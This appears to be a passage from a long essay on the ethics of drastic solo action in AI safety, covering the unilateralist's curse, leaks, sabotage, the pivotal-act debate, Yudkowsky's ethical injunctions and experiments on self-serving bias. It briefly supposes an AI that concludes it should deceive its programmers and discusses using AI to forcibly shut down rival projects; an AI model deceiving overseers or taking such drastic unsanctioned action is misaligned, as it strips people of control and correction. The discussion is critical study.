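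The researcher can apply the rule, but it does not give her a clear answer. If everyone had known that she would leak such plans, the lab might have kept them from her, and she would have lost the chance to do good in her job. But the lab might instead have dropped the plans, knowing that she would expose them. And if she were known to keep such plans secret, the public would know that she would stay silent about a danger to their lives. To weigh these effects, she has to guess how the lab would have behaved, with no record of labs in that position to go on.

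*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* raises a worry about integrity like Cocking and Oakley's, that people may be more suspicious of someone who keeps it only for its consequences. It is easier to trust a person who hates lying than one who only wants to avoid a reputation for lying. These are intuitions that experiments on trust can test, but Christiano's own method gives them some support. If everyone knew what kind of person the researcher was, they would also know that large enough stakes would change her mind.

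## The unilateralist's curse and drastic solo action on AI

Christiano's rule is about what other people expect of one person. Good intentions can also go wrong when nobody has promised anything, because several people can each take the same step alone. Suppose twenty employees have seen the researcher's dangerous plans, all of them want to prevent a catastrophe, and a leak would in fact do harm. Even if nineteen judge this correctly and keep quiet, the leak will still happen if the twentieth wrongly decides that leaking would help.

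*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, the most optimistic one determines whether the act happens, so it happens too often. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, as many other people could have done. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

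### One optimist among several judges

In the model, N agents all want an initiative to go ahead if and only if its true value is positive. Each agent sees only the true value plus her own random error, and acts if the total is above zero. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The initiative happens if at least one agent acts, and its value is the same whoever acts.

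Suppose the initiative is harmful, with a true value of −1. An agent wrongly acts if her error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 0.159. Each agent therefore refrains with probability 0.841, all N refrain with probability 0.841ᴺ, and at least one acts with probability 1 − 0.841ᴺ. That is 0.29 for two agents, about 0.50 for four, 0.58 for five and 0.97 for twenty.

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The agents' errors cancel out on average, but the agent with the highest estimate determines whether the group acts, and that estimate tends to be too high. Underestimates rarely prevent a good action. If the action's true value is +1, the chance that all five agents wrongly hold back is about 1 in 10,000.

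Worse initiatives tempt fewer people, but a large enough group is still likely to contain someone who is tempted. If an initiative's true value is −2, each agent mistakenly acts only 2.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one acts is 11% with five agents and 90% with a hundred.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". When any member of a group could act alone, someone acting for the common good should reduce their own chance of doing so by enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways to do this.

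The most obvious remedy for the unilateralist's curse is to pool information. If the agents share their data and reasoning, they may come to agree. But they may not know who the others are, and sometimes they disagree about whether to share the information at all. Even after hearing the same facts, people often disagree.

An agent who cannot talk to the others can discount her own estimate, as a sensible bidder bids less than she thinks the item is worth. Her decision matters only if nobody else acts, so she should ask what the initiative is worth on the assumption that she is the most optimistic member of the group. The authors assume that, before anyone estimates it, the initiative's value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so good and bad initiatives are equally common and very good or very bad ones are rare. They calculate that each agent should act only if her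 estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four.

An agent who estimates an initiative's value at 0.54 should halve that to 0.27, because her errors are as large as the usual differences between initiatives. If the other agent has held back, his estimate must have been lower than 0.54. Taking that into account brings the expected value down to zero, which is why the threshold is 0.54. With four agents, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that a harmful initiative worth −1 goes ahead from 50% to 9%, while one worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

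These thresholds depend on the assumed prior, so someone who believes that most drastic acts on AI do harm should set a higher one. She also has to know roughly how many others could act, and Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas doubt that ordinary people can do such calculations in practice. A note in their earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), describes a cruder case. Each agent sees a green light for acting or a red light for not acting, and green is right 75% of the time. The group does better if each agent acts on a green light only some of the time. With five agents, equal odds of a good or bad initiative, and stakes of +1 and −1, the best rate is about 43%, which raises the expected value from 0.12 to 0.21.

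The remaining way to avoid the curse is to defer to someone or something else. Letting the group's tallest member decide would work, but nobody would accept that rule. More realistically, agents can follow existing laws and customs that discourage solo action, or hold a majority vote and accept the result. If they cannot hold a vote, each can choose to act only if she thinks a majority would approve. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

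For five agents, the chances of an initiative going ahead under each procedure are as follows.

| Procedure | Harmful initiative (−1) | Beneficial initiative (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The group acts on its average estimate | 1% | 99% |

Pooling does best, but voting comes close and does not require anyone to change her mind. Bostrom and colleagues sum up deference as "comply in action, defy in thought". An agent who loses a vote four to one may still be convinced that the others are wrong, but the results are the same whether or not the vote persuades her, because they depend only on who acts. This is useful in AI safety, where people still disagree after years of argument about whether particular steps help. The drawback is that she will sometimes obey a vote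 that is mistaken.

### Whether people already hold back too much

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle may not look good when tested against history, since much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. In the working paper, they call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

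"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests several explanations for why acting alone seems to have worked out well in the past. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who failed. Fear of authority may have held people back so much that the curse moved them closer to the right amount of solo action. Humanity may also have been lucky, if centuries of bets on science were so closely related that they amounted to one large bet that paid off. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle of conformity now, but if fear of authority still holds people back, adopting it would make matters worse. The paper suggests that scientists today face less pressure to conform than Galileo did, since they win prizes for originality.

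David Hornbein disagrees in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, arguing that conformity, loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ideas still hold people back strongly. His examples of good solo action include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be a false alarm. Hornbein grants that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for caution, but thinks people already understand the dangers there. He concludes that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to specific harms. His list of heroes is weak evidence for his view, because it leaves out people like Austin, and nobody has counted both the good and the bad cases.

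Experiments give him only partial support. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) report eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers who responded to scenarios, and laypeople who played economic games. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information. Participants often went ahead when their own information made the act look only slightly better than the alternative. Sometimes they held back from acts that looked worthwhile because they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, but on balance they acted too often. The excess was smaller when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, as would be the case for a handful of lab employees with a frightening secret. Real employees also risk dismissal and lawsuits, which may restrain them further.

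Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, accepts the model but thinks institutions often make the curse harmless. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. She should pass it on to the next stage of development, because later stages exist to catch such problems. Similarly, a market economy benefits from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless. The curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, where society has no such safeguards. Armstrong names future AI as an example of all three.

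This partly reconciles him with Hornbein. Solo initiative has probably done much good in fields where other people could stop a bad idea later. So before acting alone on AI, a person should ask whether anyone could still correct the mistake if she turned out to be wrong.

### Ellsberg and the choice of voters

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst, gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret study showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the others with clearance to read the documents presumably did not think a leak would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have concluded that he should keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that this result might seem undesirable.

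They reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted him to publish. Outsiders cannot vote on a secret without learning it, but an insider can imagine how they would vote if they knew. She then chooses whose votes to imagine, however, and a person who wants to leak will tend to imagine a sympathetic public.

One commenter on Hornbein's post thinks the model doesn't fit Ellsberg at all, because it assumes that everyone aims at the common good, and many of those who kept quiet had taken part in the conduct that the Pentagon Papers exposed. The working paper makes a related point about a cartel of mafia bosses. Each boss can destroy the cartel by withdrawing, and society is better off if each feels free to do so. If lab executives share an interest in hiding a danger, a norm that discourages employees from disclosing it on their own could serve the executives better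 than the public.

### Correlated errors and vetoes

The model also assumes that the agents' errors are independent. People who work on AI risk have often read the same essays and talked to the same colleagues, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all five agents share a single error, they act as one person and go wrong 16% of the time instead of 58%. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, they go wrong about 41% of the time.

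Correlation also makes votes less useful. With the same correlation of 0.5, a majority of five approves the harmful initiative about 11% of the time, up from 3%. A commenter on Hornbein's post imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru, so that a majority appears to support an action when only one person has judged it. The commenter recommends that people form their own views but make important decisions using the combined views of many, or "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

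The curse works in reverse when any one agent can block an initiative, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can by vetoing a resolution. If an initiative is worth +1 and five agents each have a veto, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is again 58%. A pause in AI development that required every leading lab's consent would face this problem. Under the principle of conformity, a doubtful lab should therefore be slower to refuse, just as a hopeful lab should be slower to act alone.

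### Publishing, leaking and sabotage

Publication is the clearest case of the curse in AI because it is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can recall every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) once a developer has released them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to release the weights of a model that could help create weapons of mass destruction, and opposes promising to release weights regardless of the risks.

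Several developers may be able to release comparable models. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), before OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of biological knowledge. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. If each developer followed only its own country's laws, the laws of the most permissive country would determine which models could be released.

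A developer might reply that withholding a model achieves little if dangerous people will soon get an equivalent one elsewhere. Commey (2026) models this argument in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* Under his baseline assumptions, well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute anyway, so releasing the model at the start would give new access to the rest. But casual wrongdoers, who would probably never have found a substitute, would gain almost the full benefit of the model. Commey concludes that neither release nor restriction is always better. His figures are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements.

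The reply that someone else will act anyway can also be self-fulfilling. If five developers each think a release would be harmful but expect another to go ahead soon, each has less reason to wait. They could all release models that none of them would have released if they had expected the others to wait.

Researchers who discover something dangerous have options besides publishing and staying silent. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) advise biologists to consider possible dangers before doing the work, when there is no secret to protect yet. They also suggest disclosing findings in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors. Similarly, a researcher who finds a weakness in AI safeguards could tell the developers first.

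The researcher with the dangerous plans can use the principle to check her estimate that a leak was 60% likely to help. Suppose that she and her colleagues each judge such things correctly 60% of the time, independently, and that a leak was equally likely to help or harm before anyone assessed it. If one colleague concludes that a leak would do harm, the chance that it would help falls to 50%, and she has no reason to leak. If four colleagues conclude this, the chance falls to 23%, and the expected loss from leaking is about 43,000 lives. She would not break any confidence by asking people who have already seen the plans.

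She can infer much less from her colleagues' silence than from their opinions. Suppose that nine in ten employees who favour a leak stay silent out of fear. The silence of four colleagues would then lower her estimate only from 60% to 58%, still leaving an expected gain of nearly 13,000 lives. Ellsberg could not infer much from his colleagues' silence either. So if she is afraid to ask, she should not treat their silence as opposition.

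One person can block a project by sabotaging it, so the outcome depends on whoever is most pessimistic about the project. If each of some 14,000 frontier-lab employees had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly concluding that a beneficial project must be destroyed, there would be a 75% chance that at least one of them would do so. A saboteur also cannot test her reasoning on most colleagues without giving herself away, so she cannot pool judgements with them or put the question to a vote. Her remaining safeguards are to discount her own judgement and to obey the law, and in a group of that size the discount should be very large.

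### The dispute over a pivotal act

The most drastic solo act that people in AI safety have discussed is a "pivotal act", a single large intervention that moves humanity from a dangerous path onto a safer one. Proponents usually argue that unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, could kill everyone, and that if the first group to build a safe version lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. They conclude that the first group should use its AI to shut down all the others by force. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that he had met at least a dozen people who meant this seriously.

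Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for more than two decades, argues that gentler measures would not work. In a passage that Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he says that an AI weak enough to be safe for that reason alone could not prevent all other AGI projects. He argues that using AI to improve public debate would not stop a careless lab from destroying the world six months later, but destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, would. He used the GPU example to illustrate the scale of action he thought necessary.

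Critch agrees about the danger but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow, because the lab doesn't have to do everything itself. Well before it has AGI, the lab will probably build AI with abilities that surprise people, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help to regulate the technology.

Critch also argues that an AI lab planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. The lab would have to hire people willing to act against the rest of the world. Other institutions would distrust it, and its staff would come to distrust one another. Once it had a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before rivals could stop it. Rival labs would fear an attack and race harder. Critch thinks humanity should have a way to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he objects to AI labs planning to build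 and use one themselves.

His alternative is a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change. For example, they might build a network of devices that could disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the network and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he had chosen his own example to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

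Another commenter thought the real disagreement was about institutions. In this view, people usually favour acting alone because they see no way to persuade bodies like the United Nations to care, and telling them that the job belongs to humanity does not give them a plan.

The unilateralist's curse makes both a pivotal act and an international process look worse. If several labs could carry out a pivotal act, each would judge whether its own AI was safe enough to obey orders, and the lab that most overestimated its AI's safety would be the most likely to go ahead. An international process has the opposite weakness, because one powerful government could block it. A mistaken pivotal act is the worse failure because it could itself be the catastrophe, whereas governments can try again after a failed negotiation, provided no careless lab builds a dangerous AI first.

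Critch's point about intentions does not depend on the curse. Even a lab that never misjudged its own AI would frighten its rivals if they knew its plan, just as Kydland and Prescott's planner does harm because people can predict what it will do. Critch expects departing staff to reveal the plan even if the lab tries to keep it secret.

### Founding a lab as a solo act

Founding a frontier lab is legal and looks far more ordinary than sabotage, but it resembles the other cases in some ways. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives two conditions for the curse: several actors share a goal, and more than one of them can go ahead whatever the others do. Several groups of people who worry about AI could raise the money for a lab, and none of them needs the others' consent. If another lab would make everyone hurry, the people who most underestimate that effect are the most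 likely to start one.

The model fits less well in two other respects. It assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, but founders who care about safety usually argue that their lab will be better than the others. It also assumes that one act is enough to produce the full effect. The first lab to show that a technology works may start a race, but the eighth probably changes much less. The curse is therefore a stronger objection to opening a new line of development than to joining a crowded one.

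A vote among people able to found an AI lab would also lean towards building advanced AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to undertake an initiative only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. Researchers who thought advanced AI too dangerous to build may have gone into other work, so the vote would leave them out.

A prospective founder can correct for this more easily than the researcher can, because she has not promised to keep her plans secret. She can ask critics what they think and find out how many qualified people considered founding a lab but declined because they expected it to raise the risk, rather than because they lacked money. If she turns out to be wrong, she can close the lab, though she cannot take back what its staff have learned or make its rivals slow down.

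## Self-serving judgement: the argument for ethical injunctions and the experiments

The unilateralist's curse affects even unbiased people whenever any one of them can act alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for firm rules, by contrast, is based on his view that people are biased towards conclusions that benefit themselves and cannot feel this bias. He made this case in blog posts in 2008, and people were still linking to them in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place.

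### Why feeling righteous is weak evidence

*Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with revolutions in which a rebel sincerely believes that he is morally better than the corrupt rulers he wants to replace. He takes power, and it corrupts him too. Yudkowsky thinks people inherited this pattern because ancestors who believed in their cause, won, and then enjoyed the benefits of winning left more descendants, without any of them planning it.

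If this is right, the feeling that a power grab would help everyone is weak evidence that it would. People would have that feeling whether or not it was true, since it benefited their ancestors in both cases. Yudkowsky describes people as running on "corrupted hardware". They cannot find the fault by introspection, because their biased conclusions seem true to them.

His remedy is a rule that people should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He considered the more accurate wording "even when it seems to benefit the tribe", but someone who felt that it did would answer that in his case the benefit was real.

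Yudkowsky still regards himself as a consequentialist. He calls the maxim that the end does not justify the means "consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up", because people who think the end does justify the means produce terrible results. Hare had made a similar point about people who distort their moral thinking in their own favour under stress. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic, since his rebel could make the mistake while calm and with plenty of time to think.

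Yudkowsky applies the argument to a puzzle in which the only way to save five people from a train is to push an innocent person in front of it. The philosopher posing it stipulates that the push is certain to work. One possible answer is that no human can be in that position, because anyone who felt so certain ought to doubt the feeling. Yudkowsky thinks this answer somewhat evades the question, since people can be forced into such choices.

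He also says that a society of well-calibrated AIs would not need the prohibition. Minds that overestimated how much their self-interested acts hurt others would need the opposite rule, because they would do better if they sometimes benefited themselves even when this seemed to harm the tribe. So the case for a prohibition depends on whether people underestimate or overestimate the harm they do, and that could differ from one kind of choice to another. Yudkowsky gives no data on which error people make. His evolutionary story is plausible but hard to test, though the argument would not need it if experiments showed the same bias.

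### Redoing the calculation

An ethical injunction is a rule against doing something, even when you have reasoned that it is right. Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) gives the example that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, because it is far more likely that you have made a mistake than that the murder is right.

He illustrates the idea with an AI whose programmers are still working on its goals. If the AI concludes that it ought to deceive them, the most likely explanation is that its goals are faulty. The programmers would want it to shut down at once, without first judging whether it should, because the faulty goals would distort that judgement too.

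Yudkowsky's second reason for injunctions, besides self-serving bias, is that some acts occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person deciding had not thought of. He calls such acts "black-swan bets". A liar, for instance, has to protect her lie from every fact that might expose it, and she does not know all of those facts. This reason applies even to somebody with no selfish motive.

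A consequentialist will reply that anyone who knows about both problems can include them in her calculation, and that she should rob a bank for charity if the expected benefits still outweigh the harms after a suitable discount. Yudkowsky's main answer is to ask, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" The person who overrated the robbery also chooses the size of the discount, and she can make it too small for the same reason.

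He adds that his inhibitions have protected him from deep mistakes he did not know he was making. A discount could not have protected him from these, because people can discount only for errors they suspect.

Yudkowsky also says that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always argue for more lenient rules. Modern life is more complicated than the world where their parents learned right from wrong, so one would expect some rules to need tightening, and he reports that he had to make his own much stricter. Some of the people he has in mind urged him to lie about superhuman AI to win supporters. He is relying on his impression of the people who came to him and gives no count. But anyone can apply the same check by listing the moral rules they have changed and asking whether any of the changes made their life harder.

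He allows that someone may eventually become wiser than the ethics she was taught, but says she should not test whether she has while she is tempted. He also doubts that an injunction should bind a person no matter what she learns, because the universe "isn't kind enough" for him to trust that.

Yudkowsky's own example is Knut Haukelid, who boarded a Norwegian ferry with three others during the Second World War to sink it, because it was carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman found them, believed their story that they were escaping from the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid thought of warning him but decided that this might endanger the mission. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely would not have built a bomb even with the heavy water, yet he cannot fault what Haukelid did.

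The watchman was an innocent person who had helped the saboteurs, like the person in Yudkowsky's injunction. If they were right to leave him in danger, the injunction has at least one exception, which arose when people feared a catastrophe. Many people who work on AI risk believe they are in that kind of situation now.

### A thousand tempting exceptions

Yudkowsky's claim that a mistake is more likely than a real exception depends on base rates. Suppose breaking a rule looks tempting in 1,000 situations but would do good in only 10 of them. A fairly good judge who spots 90% of the real exceptions and wrongly accepts 10% of the other cases would accept 9 real exceptions and 99 mistaken ones.

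| | Real exceptions | False exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tempting situations | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Judge breaks the rule | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Judge keeps the rule | 1 | 891 | 892 |

She breaks the rule 108 times and is right 9 times, or about 8% of the time. If breaking the rule gains G when she is right and loses C when she is wrong, she gains 9G and loses 99C compared with always keeping it. Following her judgement is therefore better only if G is more than 11 times C.

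The figure of 11 comes from multiplying the ratio of false to real exceptions (99) by the ratio of her acceptance rates for each (0.1 ÷ 0.9). If she wrongly accepted only 1% of false exceptions, the gain would need to be 1.1 times the loss. If she wrongly accepted 30%, it would need to be 33 times the loss.

A consequentialist could use this formula to decide when to break rules, but she would have to know how often she is fooled. If she is fooled 10% of the time but believes it is 1%, she will break the rule whenever the gain is more than 1.1 times the cost. She will then do harm on average whenever the true ratio of gain to cost is between 1.1 and 11. She also wants to believe that she is reliable, so her estimate of how often she is fooled is subject to the same bias it was supposed to correct for.

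Asking somebody else helps a great deal. If a second judge with the same error rates must agree, and the two make mistakes independently, they accept 8.1 real exceptions and 9.9 false ones on average. The gain from a real exception then needs to be only about 1.2 times the harm from a false one. Two people at the same lab probably share some of their mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller for them.

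High stakes can overturn the case for a strict rule. If breaking the rule in a real exception does 1,000 times as much good as breaking it in a false one does harm, a judge who trusts herself ends the 1,000 cases 8,901 units (9,000 − 99) ahead of one who always keeps the rule.

As in the earlier example of researchers who feel sure that a leak would help, whether the judge should trust herself depends on how much harm her mistakes do. If a mistake does as much harm as acting on a real exception does good, she should trust herself only if more than 10% of the tempting situations are real exceptions.

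High stakes make a real exception more valuable, but talk of extinction may also produce more false ones. If people considered ten times as many exceptions and still only 10 were real, the gain would have to be 110 times the loss. Nobody has counted real or false exceptions among people who work on AI risk, and the figure of 10 in 1,000 is only an illustration.

### When the bias favours keeping the rule

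In 2025 a critic on LessWrong objected that "naive consequentialism" had become a thought-terminating cliché, a phrase people use to end an argument they have not answered. According to the critic, Yudkowsky's followers assume they are always biased towards lying, cheating and stealing, and then refuse to consider any argument for breaking a rule, however good.

The critic imagines a person who is frightened of AI and has failed to interest the public in the danger. A friend convinces her that alarming articles about AI's water and electricity use would slow its development more effectively, though she does not share those worries. She is proud of being truthful, so publishing the articles would ruin her self-image, and she has little to gain from them. If she has any bias here, it probably makes her underrate the friend's argument. Most people also judge rule-breakers more harshly than rule-keepers,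 which gives her another reason to favor the rule.

The critic accepts that people should distrust their own desire for power. The objection applies to cases where the agent gains nothing. Yudkowsky already concedes the principle behind this objection in his remark about minds with the opposite fault.

The base-rate example shows how much this could matter. A judge who hates breaking rules might spot only 30% of the real exceptions and wrongly accept only 1% of the false ones. In the 1,000 situations, she would break the rule about 13 times and be right 3 times, or 23% of the time. For this to be worthwhile, the gain from a correct breach would need to be only 3.3 times the harm from a mistaken one. A lab employee who would lose a fortune in shares by speaking out may be in her position. The employee's belief that she should speak deserves more weight than the same belief in someone who wants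 to be famous for it, though on these numbers she would still usually be wrong.

The writer of the articles may have more to gain than the critic allows. If her campaign succeeded, she would win readers, the praise of her allies and perhaps a job. Yudkowsky's second reason for injunctions also still applies. If a journalist found out that she did not believe her own articles, people would have grounds to doubt what she and her allies said about extinction. The critic has shown that bias alone cannot justify refusing to think about her case, but has not shown that the articles would do good.

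### Taking a side

Experiments can test the claims that Yudkowsky and his critic make about which way people's judgement leans. Some of the best known used an invented lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Each participant played either the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a real judge had awarded after reading them, with a reward for accurate guesses. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes of delay.

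In these experiments the plaintiffs guessed almost twice as high as the defendants, although the researchers had assigned the roles at random. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to end up with a costly judgment. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) argue in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias comes from evaluating the information selectively. They also reviewed a field study that found biased judgements of fairness in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

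To test whether the bias caused the failures to settle, an earlier version of the experiment had some participants learn their role before reading the evidence and others only afterwards. Those who knew their role while reading settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this comparison and found a substantially smaller difference in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well competing hypotheses fit the data, gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. They still judged the replication successful, partly because the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the difference. The effect on settlement is therefore less certain than the effect on judgement.

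Arguing one side of a legal case produces a similar bias. In a class exercise reported in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned 391 law students to be counsel for the government, counsel for the defendant, or a justice in mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. Afterwards, more than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, against fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. The justices fell in between. In most classes the students had held their roles for 40 minutes or less.

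These students had no financial stake in the case, and most had never thought about it. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because such biases last after people give up their roles and no longer have a motive. People may make the evidence fit the position they have been arguing. This weakens the 2025 objection, since someone who gains nothing by breaking a rule can still become biased by arguing for breaking it. It also means a researcher who has spent two years at a frontier lab may see its plans too favourably, even if she owns no shares in the lab.

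### Not finding out

People can also protect a selfish choice by not finding out how it affects others. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. Each option would give another person either $1 or $5, and participants could click a button to find out which at no cost. In the version where the two people's interests conflicted, taking $6 left the other person with $1, while taking $5 gave both of them $5.

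A separate group saw everything from the start, and many of its members gave up a dollar to help the other person. But 44% of those who had to click the button to see the same information never did, and their group was less generous. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind version of the experiment, so it is less likely that participants were trying to impress the experimenters.

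This finding has held up better than most in the field. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided information they could easily have obtained. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) collects the rates of ignorance from 14 studies that used the original game. Of 3,332 participants, 1,492 (45%) stayed ignorant, but the rate in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%. Some experiments, including ones with Norwegian participants and ones about donations, found no effect. Some participants may have been inattentive or may not have understood that the button mattered. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether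 to look, and fell further when the information appeared unless they declined it. So the people counted as wilfully ignorant probably include some who were making excuses and others who were hardly thinking.

In an AI company, the equivalent of the button might be a safety test that nobody has ordered. A manager who never learns whether a model can help someone make a weapon never has to decide whether to delay the model's release. The experiments suggest that a company should run such tests automatically and send the results to the people who decide, without being asked. The experiments also support having rules about gathering information. A naive consequentialist could easily overlook such rules because she calculates only from what she already knows.

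Grossman and Hua mention that some participants avoided information about payoffs for the opposite reason, to commit themselves to acting generously. This is a small-scale version of an ethical injunction, since not knowing the payoffs kept them from being tempted. But such behaviour is rare, and it often disappears when the wording or incentives change slightly. An injunction that depends on never looking at the benefits would be hard to keep in AI safety, where people constantly estimate them.

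### Uncertainty as an excuse

Even someone with all the information must decide how much weight to give uncertain benefits. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) had participants value risky payments to themselves and risky payments to a charity. When their choices involved no tradeoff between their own money and the charity's, they treated the two kinds of risk very similarly. When there was a tradeoff, they became more averse to risk in the charity's payments and less averse to risk in their own.

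Both changes favoured keeping the money. When another team repeated the experiment, participants again used risk to the charity as an excuse. But they did not make themselves seem more tolerant of risk in their own payments, and the effects were generally smaller than Exley's.

This experiment is the closest to the researcher's problem, because every number she uses is uncertain. She can dismiss the leak because its benefit is speculative, or dismiss the objections to it because the harm is speculative. An executive can say that forecasts of catastrophe are too uncertain to justify a delay, while relying on equally uncertain forecasts of what a rival will do. Exley detected the excuse by comparing how people treated similar risks when their own money was and was not at stake. The executive could make the same kind of check by asking whether he would accept a forecast of the same quality if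 it counted against the release.

### Looking fair and feeling good

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied people who wanted to appear fair. Participants assigned one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task earned raffle tickets and the other earned nothing. They could flip a coin before deciding. About half did, and around 90% of them gave themselves the better task, although a fair coin would have given it to them about half the time. In one experiment this was 9 people out of 10, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Across the studies, those who flipped the coin also rated themselves as more moral and less guilty than those who did not.

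The groups of ten were small, but the pattern recurred in several of Batson's studies. Its meaning is less clear, since participants may have thought flipping a coin was the moral thing to do mainly because the experimenters had described it that way. In everyday life, few people feel obliged to flip a coin to decide who does a dull task. Still, the studies show that a person can use a fair procedure, ignore its result and feel better about herself for having used it. A company could do something similar by commissioning an outside safety review and then releasing its model whatever the reviewers found.

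A related study of hypocrisy has fared worse. In 2007 Valdesolo and DeSteno reported that people judged a transgression more leniently when a member of their own group had committed it. Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”*, repeated the study with 610 Americans divided into arbitrary groups, then ran a version with 606 Democrats and Republicans. They did not reproduce the original findings, though they found some favouritism towards the participants' own group in the first experiment and hostility towards the other party in the second. FORRT's atlas of replications records the attempt as failed in its entry *Moral Hypocrisy*.

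People also think well of their own morals. Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on a range of traits. Nearly all of them inflated their moral qualities, and by more than they inflated their competence or friendliness. When Tappin and McKay later compared such ratings with behaviour in games involving money, they found no relation between feeling morally superior and being fair or trustworthy. A person's confidence in her own goodness is therefore poor evidence of it, though these results do not show that confident people behave worse.

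Another popular idea, moral licensing, is that people who have recently done good allow themselves to behave badly. An influential 2009 study found that people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports three failed replications, with 105, 150 and 940 participants. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), which combined 115 experiments with a total of 21,770 participants, explains part of the disagreement. After correcting for journals' preference for positive results, it found a licensing effect of about half a standard deviation when other people were watching and none when nobody was.

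This pattern suggests that people allow themselves a lapse more because they expect their good reputation to excuse it than because they privately feel entitled to it. If the same is true of organisations, a lab with a public record of caution may be more willing to take a risk because it expects outsiders to forgive it. An unknown researcher deciding alone whether to leak has no such reputation to rely on.

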